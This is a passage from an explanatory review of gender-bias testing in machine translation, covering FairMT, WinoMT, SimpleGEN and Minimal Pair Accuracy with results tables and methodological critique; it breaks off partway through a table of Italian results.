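In June 2023, Google Translate correctly used "jingya" (surprised) in its Chinese translation of an English sentence about an "obedient man of the church" who was unlikely to "surprise the faithful" on matters such as sexuality and women's ordination. When "man" was changed to "lady" and "he" to "she", it used "zhongshi" (loyal) instead, so in the translation the woman was unlikely to make believers feel loyal.

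In *Fairness Testing of Machine Translation Systems*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) present this pair as a possible case of gender bias. The pair changes more than a pronoun, because "man" also became "lady", a more formal word. The mistake may have little to do with women. "The faithful" can mean believers or loyal people, and Google Translate seems to have translated it twice and dropped "surprise". Both translations also render "women's ordination" as "women's commands", an error that comparing them can't reveal because it is the same in both.

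Zeyu Sun, who had led the work on TransRepair, built FairMT with other colleagues to find such pairs automatically. The program also runs control swaps to discard pairs whose translations are unstable in general.

### Individual fairness

*Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two broad kinds of fairness. Group fairness compares whole groups. For example, it might require a bank's credit program to give good scores to equal proportions of men and women. Individual fairness requires similar results for similar people. A researcher can test it by changing only an applicant's sex and checking whether the score changes.

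FairMT applies the individual test to sentences. Sun and colleagues divide the words of a sentence x into a set A, which indicates a person's gender or country of origin, and a set N, which contains all the other words. A translation system f has a fairness problem if there is another sentence x′ for which:

f(x) ≠ f(x′), with x_p ≠ x′_p for some x_p ∈ A, and x_q = x′_q for all x_q ∈ N

Here f(x) ≠ f(x′) means that the two translations differ in meaning, and x_p ≠ x′_p means that the swapped words belong to different groups, as "he" and "she" do. The condition x_q = x′_q means that every other word keeps its meaning.

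Read literally, this formula classifies any unstable translation as unfair, even if changing almost any other word would have caused the same error. The control swap is meant to address this.

### How FairMT tests a sentence

FairMT creates its sentence pairs with a method from *BiasFinder* (2021), a tool for detecting bias in sentiment analysis (the automatic rating of text as positive or negative). The method finds the first personal name in a sentence and the pronouns that refer to it. It then writes one version with a female name and feminine pronouns, and another with a male name and masculine pronouns. The 30 American names for each gender make 900 possible name pairs, and FairMT randomly picks up to ten for each sentence. If a sentence has no name, FairMT changes only gendered words such as "he" and "man".

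Sun and colleagues generated 36,514 gender tests from 5,406 sentences of news commentary. They checked 100 by hand and rejected one, which changed "She" to "He" in "She has been called the Queen of Elections".

FairMT then has both versions translated into Chinese and compares the meaning of the two translations, whereas TransRepair compared their wording. It uses SBERT, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, and scores the pair by the cosine of the two vectors, as TransRepair does with single words. Translations that use different synonyms can still get a high score. FairMT flags a pair if the score is below a chosen threshold.

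As a control, FairMT then replaces one word unrelated to gender in each sentence of a flagged pair with a word of similar meaning, such as "solved" for "fixed". It creates up to five altered versions of each sentence and scores each version's translation against the translation of the sentence it came from. If any of these scores is also below the threshold, FairMT discards the pair as a case of poor translation. It reports a pair only if the gender swap alone caused a failure.

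### Two reversed meanings

One of the English sentences says that an embarrassment involving a man called Lance "reveals a level of incompetence beyond anything suspected so far". Transformer, a translation model that Sun and colleagues trained themselves, produced a Chinese translation saying that Lance's ability was beyond doubt. When FairMT replaced "Lance" with "Julie", the translation correctly mentioned incompetence. Anyone who saw only this pair would probably take it for blatant sexism, because the man is described as able and the woman as incompetent. The similarity score was 0.79, just below the threshold of 0.80.

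FairMT then changed "this embarrassment" to "such embarrassment" and kept Lance's name. This time the translation described Lance as incompetent too. The score was again 0.79, so FairMT discarded the pair.

Discarding the pair was reasonable, but gender may still have had some influence. The model was evidently nearly undecided between "ability" and "incompetence", and a slight association between men and ability could tip that choice as easily as the word "such" did. To find out, a researcher would have to translate many rewordings with both male and female names and count how often the translations described each gender as able. A filter that removes every unstable pair probably removes some real bias as well.

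Google Translate produced a reversal of meaning that remained after the control swaps. In the English sentence, it is "unlikely that feminism played any role in President Emily's decision" to go to war, and the Chinese translation kept this meaning. When the name was changed to "President Lance", the translation dropped "unlikely" and read that feminism "played any role", which is as odd in Chinese as it is in English. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that feminism did play a role, and call the change unfair to women and to the feminist movement. But the change doesn't fit a stereotype, because people would sooner associate feminism with a female president than with a male one.

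The control swaps caught a very similar mistake in another sentence. Google Translate wrote that Mildred had not promised immediate spending cuts, but that Zachary had. Replacing "additional" with "extra" in the sentence about Mildred also removed the "not", so FairMT discarded the pair. FairMT may have kept the sentence about President Lance only because none of its few control swaps triggered the same error.

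### How many pairs survived

Sun and colleagues collected Google's translations between June and September 2023. Besides their own Transformer, they tested T5, an older language model they trained further on news commentary. The table shows how many gender pairs FairMT flagged and how many remained after the control swaps.

| Threshold | Google Translate | T5 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46 → 39 | 274 → 166 | 432 → 338 |
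| 0.75 | 107 → 81 | 521 → 316 | 751 → 560 |
| 0.80 | 283 → 211 | 1,019 → 622 | 1,296 → 913 |
| 0.85 | 964 → 659 | 2,320 → 1,345 | 2,287 → 1,469 |

The surviving pairs make up 0.1% to 1.8% of the 36,514 tests for Google Translate, 0.5% to 3.7% for T5 and 0.9% to 4.0% for the Transformer. The paper's headline totals are higher (832, 1,984 and 2,627) because they also include pairs of names from different countries. Across the four thresholds, the control swaps removed 29% of the flagged gender pairs for Google Translate, 41% for T5 and 31% for the Transformer.

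These counts depend heavily on the threshold. Google's rises seventeenfold between 0.70 and 0.85, and there is no natural cutoff. A threshold of 0.75 would have missed the Lance and Julie pair, in which the meaning is reversed.

The researchers also examined up to 50 surviving pairs for each system at each threshold. The two translations differed in meaning in 72% to 76% of the Google pairs, 80% to 96% of the T5 pairs and 88% to 98% of the Transformer pairs. For Google, the share was no lower at 0.85 than at 0.70. This suggests that FairMT misses many real differences because they score above 0.85, so even 1.8% may underestimate how often the meaning changes.

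The tests also aren't independent. A single fragile sentence can be tested with ten pairs of names and count as ten fairness problems.

### Whether the errors favor men

Sun and colleagues also judged whether each pair in these samples was discriminatory, meaning it appeared to favor or disfavor one gender unfairly. They labeled 64% to 68% of the Google pairs discriminatory, compared with 26% to 40% of the T5 pairs and 20% to 32% of the Transformer pairs. They conclude that discrimination is most serious in Google Translate, even though it had the fewest surviving pairs.

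The shares exaggerate the difference between the systems. Multiplying them by the number of surviving pairs at a threshold of 0.85 gives about 420 discriminatory pairs for Google, 540 for T5 and 350 for the Transformer. Each figure is between 1% and 1.5% of all the tests. These are rough estimates because they are based on samples of 50.

Calling a pair discriminatory also doesn't explain how it arose. Random mistakes would produce about as many pairs that look unfair to men as pairs that look unfair to women, so evidence of bias has to come from an imbalance between the two.

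When the researchers compared the two Google Translate outputs in each sampled pair, the one with the male name was better in 71% of cases at the 0.85 threshold. For T5 the average was 56%, and for the Transformer the split was nearly even.

The Google figure is the study's best evidence of gender bias. If about 35 of the sampled pairs had a clear winner, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 2% of the time. However, the split was more lopsided at 0.85 than at the other three thresholds, and several of the pairs may come from the same sentence. The paper also doesn't mention hiding the names from the people judging quality.

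Even taken at face value, the imbalance affects few translations. If 71% of Google's 659 surviving pairs favor the man, the male version is better in about 1.3% of all tests and the female version in about 0.5%. Sun and colleagues didn't compare quality in the other 98%, where smaller differences could favor either gender. Detecting those differences would require comparing quality on unfiltered text.

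Their evidence of stereotypes in word choice is weaker. They compared how often Chinese words appeared with male and female names in the surviving pairs, and found that Google used "jucuo" (measure) more with men and "zhudongxing" (initiative) more with women, which they suggest reflects stereotypes. But both words can translate the English "initiative", and the paper gives the same figure, nine, for each. If these figures are counts, one sentence about an initiative, tested with ten pairs of names, could account for both. Among thousands of words, some will lean toward one gender by chance, and the study has no baseline to show how many.

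### Fairer translations were also better

Sun and colleagues found that fairer translation was also more accurate, whereas researchers often find that making a machine learning system fairer makes it less accurate. Google Translate, the best of the three systems, had the fewest surviving pairs. Within each system, translations with no detected fairness problem also had higher BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation. Averaged over the gender and country tests, these scores were 20% higher for Google, 21% for T5 and 30% for the Transformer.

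The researchers also fitted a curve that predicts the similarity score y from the BLEU score x:

y = 1 / (1 + e^−(kx + b))

A positive k means that better translations change less after a swap. For gender, k was 2.22 for Google, 2.30 for T5 and 1.69 for the Transformer. If BLEU runs from 0 to 1, Google's value means that a 0.1 rise in BLEU would lift a similarity of 0.90 to about 0.92. The effect is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

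The usual trade-off concerns what happens when developers alter a system to make it fairer. Sun and colleagues instead compared easy and hard sentences within unaltered systems, so their result doesn't really contradict that trade-off. Systems are more likely to translate a long, complicated sentence poorly, and also more likely to change its translation after any small edit. General instability would therefore produce the same correlation even if gender played no part.

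### Whether the control is strong enough

A gender swap usually changes a name and one or more pronouns, while a control swap changes a single word to a near-synonym. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show why this difference matters, using medical questions instead of translations. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone does not show that the model is sensitive to gender.

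Larger edits also changed more answers. Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 whether patients could manage their condition at home. When they reworded 5% of the text, 6% of the answers changed, and when they reworded 60%, 14% did. They recommend a control that changes as much text as the gender swap does. By this standard, FairMT's control changes too little text, so some of the surviving pairs probably reflect general instability.

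FairMT partly makes up for this by running several control swaps and discarding a pair if any of them fails, but it ran only about five per flagged pair on average. A translation that goes wrong after one in five harmless edits would still pass all five control swaps about a third of the time.

The scoring also makes gender swaps look worse than control swaps. A gender swap changes the name and usually the pronouns in the translation, which lowers the similarity score even if everything else matches, while a control swap leaves them the same. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022) avoided a similar problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* by replacing every name in the Chinese translations with the Chinese word for "he" before scoring their sentiment.

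Their study also shows that individual names can affect a translation, apart from gender. One commercial system translated "sensational" with a word meaning "appalling" when the speech was Alice's, and with one meaning "startling" when it was James's. This difference may come from the particular names rather than from gender bias. When Wang and colleagues put the names of celebrities into 30 ambiguous sentences, the averages for men and women were similar, but the differences between individual names were much larger. The system chose the favorable meaning in 47% of the sentences for one celebrity and in 67% for another.

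Sun and colleagues describe a stricter check that would help. If "John" and "Ann" lead to different translations, a tester could try other male and female names to see whether the difference persists. They decided against it because most fairness tests use a single replacement.

FairMT's country tests come close to this check, because they swap two names of the same gender from different countries and leave the pronouns unchanged. At a threshold of 0.80, before any control swaps, FairMT flagged 3.4% of the country tests and 3.5% of the gender tests for the Transformer, so changing a person's gender disturbed its translations hardly more than changing the name. For Google Translate the figures were 0.3% and 0.8%, so a gender swap had a larger effect, though the changed pronouns may explain part of it. The comparison is imperfect because a system can also be biased about nationality.

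Some of the swaps changed more than gender. In one published example, the female version has "woman" where the male version has "father", and it continues "if she is elected, it is this man who will govern". The sentence about promised spending cuts begins "Nor is Mildred promise", without the possessive "'s". Broken English like this can itself cause translation errors.

FairMT can miss bias as well as overstate it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that SBERT may give a high score to two translations that share a bias. A bias may also be too weak to change the output in most cases. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open language model, read biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, yet the final answer changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a rewording. FairMT compares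 only finished translations, so a bias of this kind would show up only where two translations were already almost equally likely.

### Language models since 2023

Sun and colleagues left ChatGPT and similar models for future work, and nobody seems to have run the test on them since. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes metamorphic testing of language models in general as "surprisingly understudied". Cho and colleagues catalogued 191 such tests but left out papers that look only at fairness or bias.

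Among newer studies of gender in translation, *HALF* (2025) covers Claude 4 and o4-mini and compares translations of pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. *Translate With Care* (2025) tests translation from languages with genderless pronouns and finds that GPT-4 and Google Translate favored male pronouns by a factor of four to six in leadership and professional contexts. Neither study measures how often "she" changes the meaning of an unrelated word.

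If the test were repeated on language models, translating each version several times would account for random variation in their answers, but Yang and colleagues found that this isn't a sufficient control. When they tested Llama 3.1 on medical questions, the effect was larger than the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt in 14 of 24 comparisons. Twelve of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effects of rewordings of matching length.

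## WinoMT: doctors, nurses and the pronoun that identifies them

In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", the doctor is a woman. "Her" can't refer to the nurse, because English would then need "herself". The nurse could be a man or a woman, so a correct Spanish translation is "La doctora le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara con el procedimiento", or the same sentence with "al enfermero" instead of "a la enfermera".

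If the pronoun were "him", only the first two words would have to change, to "El doctor". The "le" before "ayudara" can mean "him" or "her", so only those two words show the doctor's gender. A system that writes "El doctor" for both English sentences has lost that information.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses this sentence to illustrate a common mistake, in which the doctor becomes "el doctor" and the nurse "la enfermera". It also introduces WinoMT, a set of 3,888 such sentences with a program that scores the translations automatically. WinoMT was the first large test of gender bias in machine translation, and many later studies use or adapt it.

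### The 3,888 sentences

Each sentence mentions two people by their roles, usually jobs, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. Stanovsky and colleagues took the sentences from two 2018 test sets, which other researchers had written to check whether programs link pronouns to the right person. Winogender supplied 720 sentences and WinoBias 3,168. In total, 1,822 have a masculine pronoun, 1,826 a feminine one and 240 a neutral one.

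The WinoBias sentences form a pro-stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical subset of 1,584 sentences each, based on US labor statistics. Both subsets contain the same professions with opposite pronouns, so a housekeeper is "she" in the first and "he" in the second. Manna and colleagues later used the resulting sentence pairs to calculate Minimal Pair Accuracy.

Because of this balance, a system can't score well by applying one fixed rule. It is right about half the time whether it translates everyone as masculine or always follows the stereotype.

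### How the scoring works

The scoring doesn't require a human translation. A program called fast_align estimates which word in the translation corresponds to "doctor", based on which English and Spanish words tend to occur together across the whole set of translations. A morphological analyzer then determines that word's grammatical gender from its form. For Arabic, Stanovsky and colleagues simply check for the letter ta marbuta, a feminine ending. If the pronoun is "her" and the noun is feminine, the translation counts as correct, even if the rest of the sentence is wrong.

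The researchers calculate three figures. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the person has the right gender. The masculine-feminine gap compares how well a system handles men and women, using a measure called F1. For men, F1 combines precision (how many of the people the system made masculine really are men) with recall (how many of the men it made masculine):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

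ΔG = F1(masculine) − F1(feminine)

The stereotype gap compares the two subsets:

ΔS = score(pro-stereotypical) − score(anti-stereotypical)

The 2019 paper describes this score as F1 too, but Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that the published code uses accuracy.

Here is how three imaginary systems would do on a test with equal numbers of men and women and no neutral pronouns:

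| System | Accuracy | Masculine-feminine gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone masculine | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The system that makes everyone masculine has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% for men, which gives an F1 of 67. Its F1 for women is 0, because it never translates a woman as feminine.

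### The scores of 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services in eight languages. The services have changed since then, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The first four columns of figures give accuracy as percentages.

| Language | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | SYSTRAN | Google's masculine-feminine gap | Google's stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
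| Spanish | 53.1 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 45.6 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| French | 63.6 | 44.7 | 55.2 | 45.0 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Italian | 39.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Russian | 37.7 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 11.4 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4 | 41.3 | – | 28.9 | 43.6 | 10.8 |
| Hebrew | 53.7 | 48.1 | 50.5 | 46.6 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Arabic | 48.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 16.1 |
| German | 59.4 | 74.1 | 62.4 | 48.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

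Microsoft's German translations had the best accuracy and a masculine-feminine gap of zero, but their stereotype gap was 30.2. The system handled men and women equally well overall but did much worse when a person's job didn't fit the gender stereotype. SYSTRAN's French translations had a masculine-feminine gap of 44.0 and a stereotype gap of only 9.4. A small stereotype gap isn't by itself a sign of fairness, because a system that translates almost everyone as masculine can't have a large one.

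The stereotype gap was positive for every service in every language, from 5.3 for SYSTRAN's Arabic to 47.3 for Amazon's Hebrew. This is strong evidence of gender bias, because the two subsets contain the same professions and general instability should cause about as many errors in each.

### What "pretty" changes

One WinoMT sentence reads "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen." Google Translate correctly translated "because she" into Spanish as "porque ella", but used the masculine "el panadero" for the baker, so the noun did not match the pronoun. When Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before "baker", Google Translate used the feminine "la panadera bonita".

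The researchers then described the women as "pretty" and the men as "handsome" throughout the test set. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. They give no figures for the other five languages, saying only that the adjectives helped in some languages.

The adjective shouldn't be necessary, since "she" already shows that the baker is a woman. "Pretty" probably helps because it is right next to the noun and writers use it mostly for women, so the system can get the gender right without linking a distant pronoun to the baker. The result suggests that Google's system chose a gender by weighing associations, with "baker" favoring the masculine, "pretty" favoring the feminine, and the pronoun counting for less than it should have.

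The experiment has no control, however. Adding a word like "tall" would have tested whether any adjective can change the gender, and calling the men "pretty" would have tested whether the word's association with women can override a correct cue. The method also can't be used to fix translations, because someone has to know which person is the woman before adding the word.

### Artificial sentences and scoring errors

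People seldom need to translate sentences like those in WinoMT, such as one about a janitor who dislikes a baker. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial examples may introduce biases of their own, and that developers could easily tune a system to a test of this size. But artificial examples let researchers change only the pronoun, whereas ordinary text rarely contains the same sentence with both pronouns. Other researchers have since collected BUG, a set of 108,000 sentences from real text. *The power of Prompts* (Sant, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) reports that people have checked 1,717 of these by hand.

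Some of the source sentences also have flaws. *WinoPron* (2024) notes that some Winogender sentences meant to form matched pairs differ in structure, and that 17% of the templates need further changes to work with "they", since "he was" becomes "they were". Winogender makes up less than a fifth of WinoMT, so these flaws probably don't affect the overall scores much.

A more serious objection is that bias scores can depend on the exact wording of a test. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, made small changes to the templates of four bias tests. One test uses the template "[person] is [trait]" to measure whether a language model associates a trait more with men than with women. With the original wording, the model associated 21% of the negative traits more with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 71%, and changing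 it to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. In a test of sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the conclusion about whether the model was biased, or in which direction.

None of the four tests involved translation. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant because it reworded Winogender itself. It counted how often a program linked the pronoun to a different person when "he" became "she". Adding an irrelevant detail, such as "who just returned from the beach", changed the measured bias and even the ranking of the programs. SpanBERT appeared less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when such a clause followed the second person mentioned.

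WinoMT is probably less sensitive to wording than a test with a single template, because it averages over many different sentences. Wording is also unlikely to explain the stereotype gap, which favored stereotypical roles in all 31 combinations of service and language. But the possible effect of wording is a good reason not to rank two systems whose scores differ by only a few points.

The scoring program makes mistakes too. Native speakers checked 100 translations for each system and language, and the program's results matched their judgments 87% of the time on average. This is a good result, since two native speakers agreed with each other 90% of the time. Some mistakes come from features of particular languages. The Hebrew words for a male and a female baker look the same without vowel marks, and the article "l'" in French and Italian can be masculine or feminine. Manna and colleagues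 explain that a translation counts as an error if the program finds no gender.

This probably lowered several of the 2019 scores. A system that chose genders at random would score about 47% if it got all 240 neutral sentences wrong, and no service reached 47% in Italian, Russian or Ukrainian. Services are unlikely to be that much worse than chance, so many of these "errors" may be translations in which the program couldn't detect a gender. Even a perfect system might not reach 100%. In the Italian results of Manna and colleagues, the overall scores match the separate scores for men and women only if nearly every neutral sentence counts as wrong, which would limit the maximum to 94%.

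In Russian, a masculine noun may be the right translation for a woman. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, give the example of "vrachikha", a feminine form of "vrach" (doctor). Russians consider it rude, so they use "vrach" for women as well. WinoMT counts "vrach" as an error when the doctor is a woman. The paper labels the professions whose masculine noun is also used for women, so they can be analyzed separately.

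### Sentences with only one possible reading

Like many WinoMT sentences, the baker sentence is also grammatically ambiguous. "She" could refer to the janitor, and "el panadero" would then be acceptable. Human readers agree on the intended meaning about 95% of the time on the two source test sets, but they have to rely on context.

Readers also interpret pronouns in ways unrelated to gender stereotypes. Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe several such tendencies, including assuming that a pronoun refers to the subject of the main clause or to the nearest noun. Some verbs also create expectations. After "the mechanic called the customer because", most people expect to hear something about the mechanic. A translation system with similar tendencies could link a pronoun to the wrong person without being biased about jobs. This would lower its accuracy but wouldn't explain the stereotype gap,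 because the same tendencies apply to "he" and "she".

*Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (Renduchintala, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) avoids the ambiguity by using sentences that mention only one person, such as "That physician is a funny lady!" Four commercial English-to-Spanish systems all translated "that physician" as the masculine "ese médico". One of them wrote "¡Ese médico es una mujer divertida!", which uses the masculine form even though it calls the physician a woman.

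Their test set, SimpleGEN, contains short sentences of this type, such as "My sister is a mechanic." It uses a list of acceptable translations for each job instead of the morphological analyzer. The table shows how often a Transformer model they trained produced the right gender.

| Job and person | Spanish | German |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a job associated with men | 88.2% | 74.2% |
| Woman in a job associated with women | 69.4% | 57.5% |
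| Man in a job associated with women | 48.1% | 52.3% |
| Woman in a job associated with men | 41.7% | 31.6% |

The results show both a preference for the masculine and an effect of the stereotype. Each sentence is about one person, so linking the pronoun to someone else can't be the cause.

Renduchintala and Williams (2022) extended the approach to 20 languages in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*. They wrote a small grammar that generates up to 1.8 million sentences, such as "My nurse is a good father." Each sentence contains a job and at least one gender cue, such as "father", "aunt" or "herself", that can grammatically refer only to the person with that job.

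The best of the four open models Renduchintala and Williams tested was the larger version of Meta's M2M-100. It chose the right gender in 74% of the sentences in Portuguese, 73% in German, 63% in Spanish and 44% in Urdu. In Spanish, 20% had the wrong gender and the other 17% were inconclusive, often because of a mistranslation such as "la ingeniería" (engineering) for "the engineer". The scoring also doesn't check whether the noun is the right word. "Mi hermana es carpenteria" counts as a correct translation of "My sister is a carpenter" because the noun is feminine, even though it is a misspelling of the word for carpentry.

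Accuracy fell more for women than for men when the person's gender didn't match the job's stereotype. When M2M-100 translated into German, accuracy for men was 13 percentage points lower in jobs associated with women than in jobs associated with men, while accuracy for women was 31 points lower in jobs associated with men than in jobs associated with women. The corresponding drops in Spanish were 12 and 27 points.

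Renduchintala and Williams also invented jobs such as "plumbervist" and "farper" to remove stereotypes altogether. The models were still more accurate for men than for women, which suggests a masculine default that doesn't depend on the job. But the invented words weren't entirely neutral. Among them, "nurson" had the highest accuracy for women and the lowest for men, probably because the models split unfamiliar words into pieces and recognized part of "nurse".

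Accuracy was about the same whether the gender cue came before the job, as in "He works as an engineer", or after it, as in "That engineer is my sister". The researchers had expected an earlier cue to help more, because a model writes its translation from left to right and would have already translated "he" when it got to "engineer".

Their adjectives provide part of the control that the "pretty" experiment lacked. Models did better on "The nanny is my sexy sister" than on "The nanny is my logical sister", so the type of adjective matters, not just its presence. It made no difference whether the adjective described the job or the relative. A stereotyped adjective could affect the result even when a word like "sister" made the gender unmistakable.

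Removing the ambiguity did not make the test easier. In Italian, OPUS-MT chose the right gender in 41% of these sentences and mBART in 47%, while Manna and colleagues report 43% and 61% for them on WinoMT. The scoring programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but ambiguity is probably not the main reason for low scores on WinoMT. The unambiguous sentences are also even stranger than WinoMT's, and people will rarely need to translate one like "The sheriff is my feminine brother."

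### Faster translation with more gender errors

Renduchintala and colleagues created SimpleGEN to study what happens when developers make a translation model faster. They tested four methods:

- Greedy search keeps only the most probable next word at each step, instead of comparing several partial translations.
- An average attention network gives equal weight to all the words that the model has already written.
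- A shallow decoder has fewer layers in the part of the model that writes the translation.
- Quantization stores the numbers in the model less precisely, here with 8 bits each.

Developers usually check such changes with BLEU, which can miss losses in gender accuracy. With an average attention network, the German model's BLEU score fell only from 27.2 to 27.1, but its accuracy for women in jobs associated with men fell from 31.6% to 23.9%. Its accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences rose slightly, from 67.7% to 68.5%. Greedy search was less harmful, and with it accuracy on anti-stereotypical Spanish sentences rose from 44.2% to 44.9%.

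Developers often combine several of these methods. The fastest combination in the study took about a fifth of the original time.

| | Spanish, original | Spanish, fastest | German, original | German, fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 3,663 | 680 | 3,653 | 733 |
| BLEU | 33.2 | 31.1 | 27.2 | 24.7 |
| Pro-stereotypical accuracy | 80.9% | 73.1% | 67.7% | 61.0% |
| Anti-stereotypical accuracy | 44.2% | 34.9% | 39.7% | 23.3% |
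| Accuracy for women in jobs associated with men | 41.7% | 29.5% | 31.6% | 14.8% |

Renduchintala and colleagues emphasize that accuracy fell by a much larger percentage than BLEU. That comparison is a little unfair because the scales are so different, and most developers would notice a loss of two BLEU points. The result for the average attention network is more convincing, since BLEU barely changed while gender errors clearly increased.

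BLEU is a poor measure of gender errors, and a general test set has few sentences about female mechanics. The faster models probably defaulted to the most common word forms, which would explain why accuracy dropped most on anti-stereotypical sentences. Developers still quantize language models, but these results come from much smaller models and may not apply to current ones.

### Results since 2024

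Google Translate's accuracy on WinoMT in Spanish rose from 53.1% in 2019 to 70.9% in 2024, when Sant and colleagues ran the test again. Its masculine-feminine gap fell from 23.4 to 2.2, which means its overall preference for men had almost disappeared on this test. But its stereotype gap was 24.3, slightly larger than before, so it had not become less dependent on stereotypes.

Sant and colleagues also tested whether better instructions could help Llama 2, Meta's language model. The 7-billion-parameter chat version scored 53.3% in Spanish. Telling it about gender bias and showing it examples from real talks lowered the score to 50.6%. It reached 65.0% only when the examples also showed the steps for working out whom the pronoun refers to. The stereotype gap fell from 32.0 to 22.1, though its translations of ordinary text became slightly worse. The model could evidently use the pronoun better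 than it normally did. The researchers chose these instructions because they worked best on WinoMT, so the 65.0% may be somewhat inflated, but bias also decreased on two other test sets.

Kappl adapted 288 of the sentences into German, which makes the task easier because German nouns for people usually show gender. "Die Managerin", for example, can only refer to a woman, but Google Translate still translated it into Spanish as the masculine "el gerente". The table gives the accuracy of six systems, as published in 2025.

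| System | Spanish | French | Italian | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 89.4% | 75.5% | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| SYSTRAN | 94.1% | 80.6% | 70.9% | 37.0% | 51.5% |
| DeepL | 83.1% | 83.3% | 61.9% | 42.3% | – |
| Amazon | 72.7% | 68.0% | 58.9% | 47.3% | 59.2% |
| Google | 66.8% | 64.2% | 52.0% | 42.7% | 55.2% |
| Microsoft | 62.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 54.0% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive language model even when it was new, was the most accurate in all seven languages Kappl tested. Some of the other services may translate from German to Spanish through English, where "Managerin" becomes "manager". This could explain some of their errors, but Kappl doesn't test it. The true scores are probably higher for most systems, because fast_align often failed on the more complex German sentences and those cases count as errors.

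GPT-4o-mini's stereotype gap was −0.8 in Spanish and 2.3 in Italian. With only 121 sentences in each subset, a gap of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. In Russian the gap was −15.5, so the model did better when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the job. Kappl suggests that the model had too little Russian training data, but this wouldn't explain why it made more errors when the gender matched the stereotype.

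In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) tested open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters on WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT. Many of their systems combine a speech recognizer, which transcribes the English, with a language model, which translates it. They measured the gap between F1 for men and F1 for women as a percentage of the men's score. With Gemma 3 as the language model, F1 was 25% to 27% lower for women with all four speech recognizers. It was 18% to 19% lower with Aya Expanse, and 3% to 4% higher with Tower+, which its developers had tuned for translation.

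The results therefore depended heavily on the language model and hardly at all on the speech recognizer. Systems that process speech directly varied even more, from 9% for Voxtral to 66% for Phi-4-Multimodal, so recent systems don't necessarily handle gender well. However, Papi and colleagues don't report the stereotype gap, which can remain large after the gap between men and women has nearly disappeared, as Google's Spanish translations show.

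Few scores on WinoMT's original English sentences are available for the leading commercial models of 2026. Murillo and colleagues adapted WinoMT to Basque, but their sentences leave gender open, so masculine and feminine translations are both acceptable and accuracy can't be measured. ChatGPT's use of "il contadino" for a female farmer shows that such errors still occurred in September 2025, but a single example can't show how common they were.

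## Counting only the pairs translated correctly both ways

A program that always translates "the librarian" as "la bibliotecaria" is right whenever the English has "she", so a program that ignores every pronoun in WinoMT can still score close to 50%. One that scores 60% may be following the pronoun in only a fifth of the sentences.

Manna and colleagues introduced Minimal Pair Accuracy in 2025. They matched WinoMT's pro-stereotypical sentences with the anti-stereotypical sentences that differ only in the pronoun, which gave nearly 1,600 minimal pairs. The score is the share of these pairs in which the profession has the right gender in both translations, so a system gets no credit for getting only one right.

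The program that always writes "la bibliotecaria" scores 0 on pairs about librarians. But a program that ignored the pronoun and picked a gender at random each time would get about 25%, so a low score above zero doesn't prove that a program uses the pronoun.

### Six systems in Italian

Manna and colleagues first tested three translation models: OPUS-MT, mBART and a small version of NLLB-200. In 2026, they added three language models that have the same design and size (7 billion parameters) but differ in their training. Llama 2 is Meta's general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 after further training on text in several languages, including parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on examples of instructions and good responses for translation tasks.

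All six translated from English into Italian. The first three columns of figures show ordinary gender accuracy on the whole of WinoMT.

| System | Men | Women | Overall | Minimal Pair Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 42.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6% | 41.8% | 57.0% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 48.9% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 47.4% | 12.3% |
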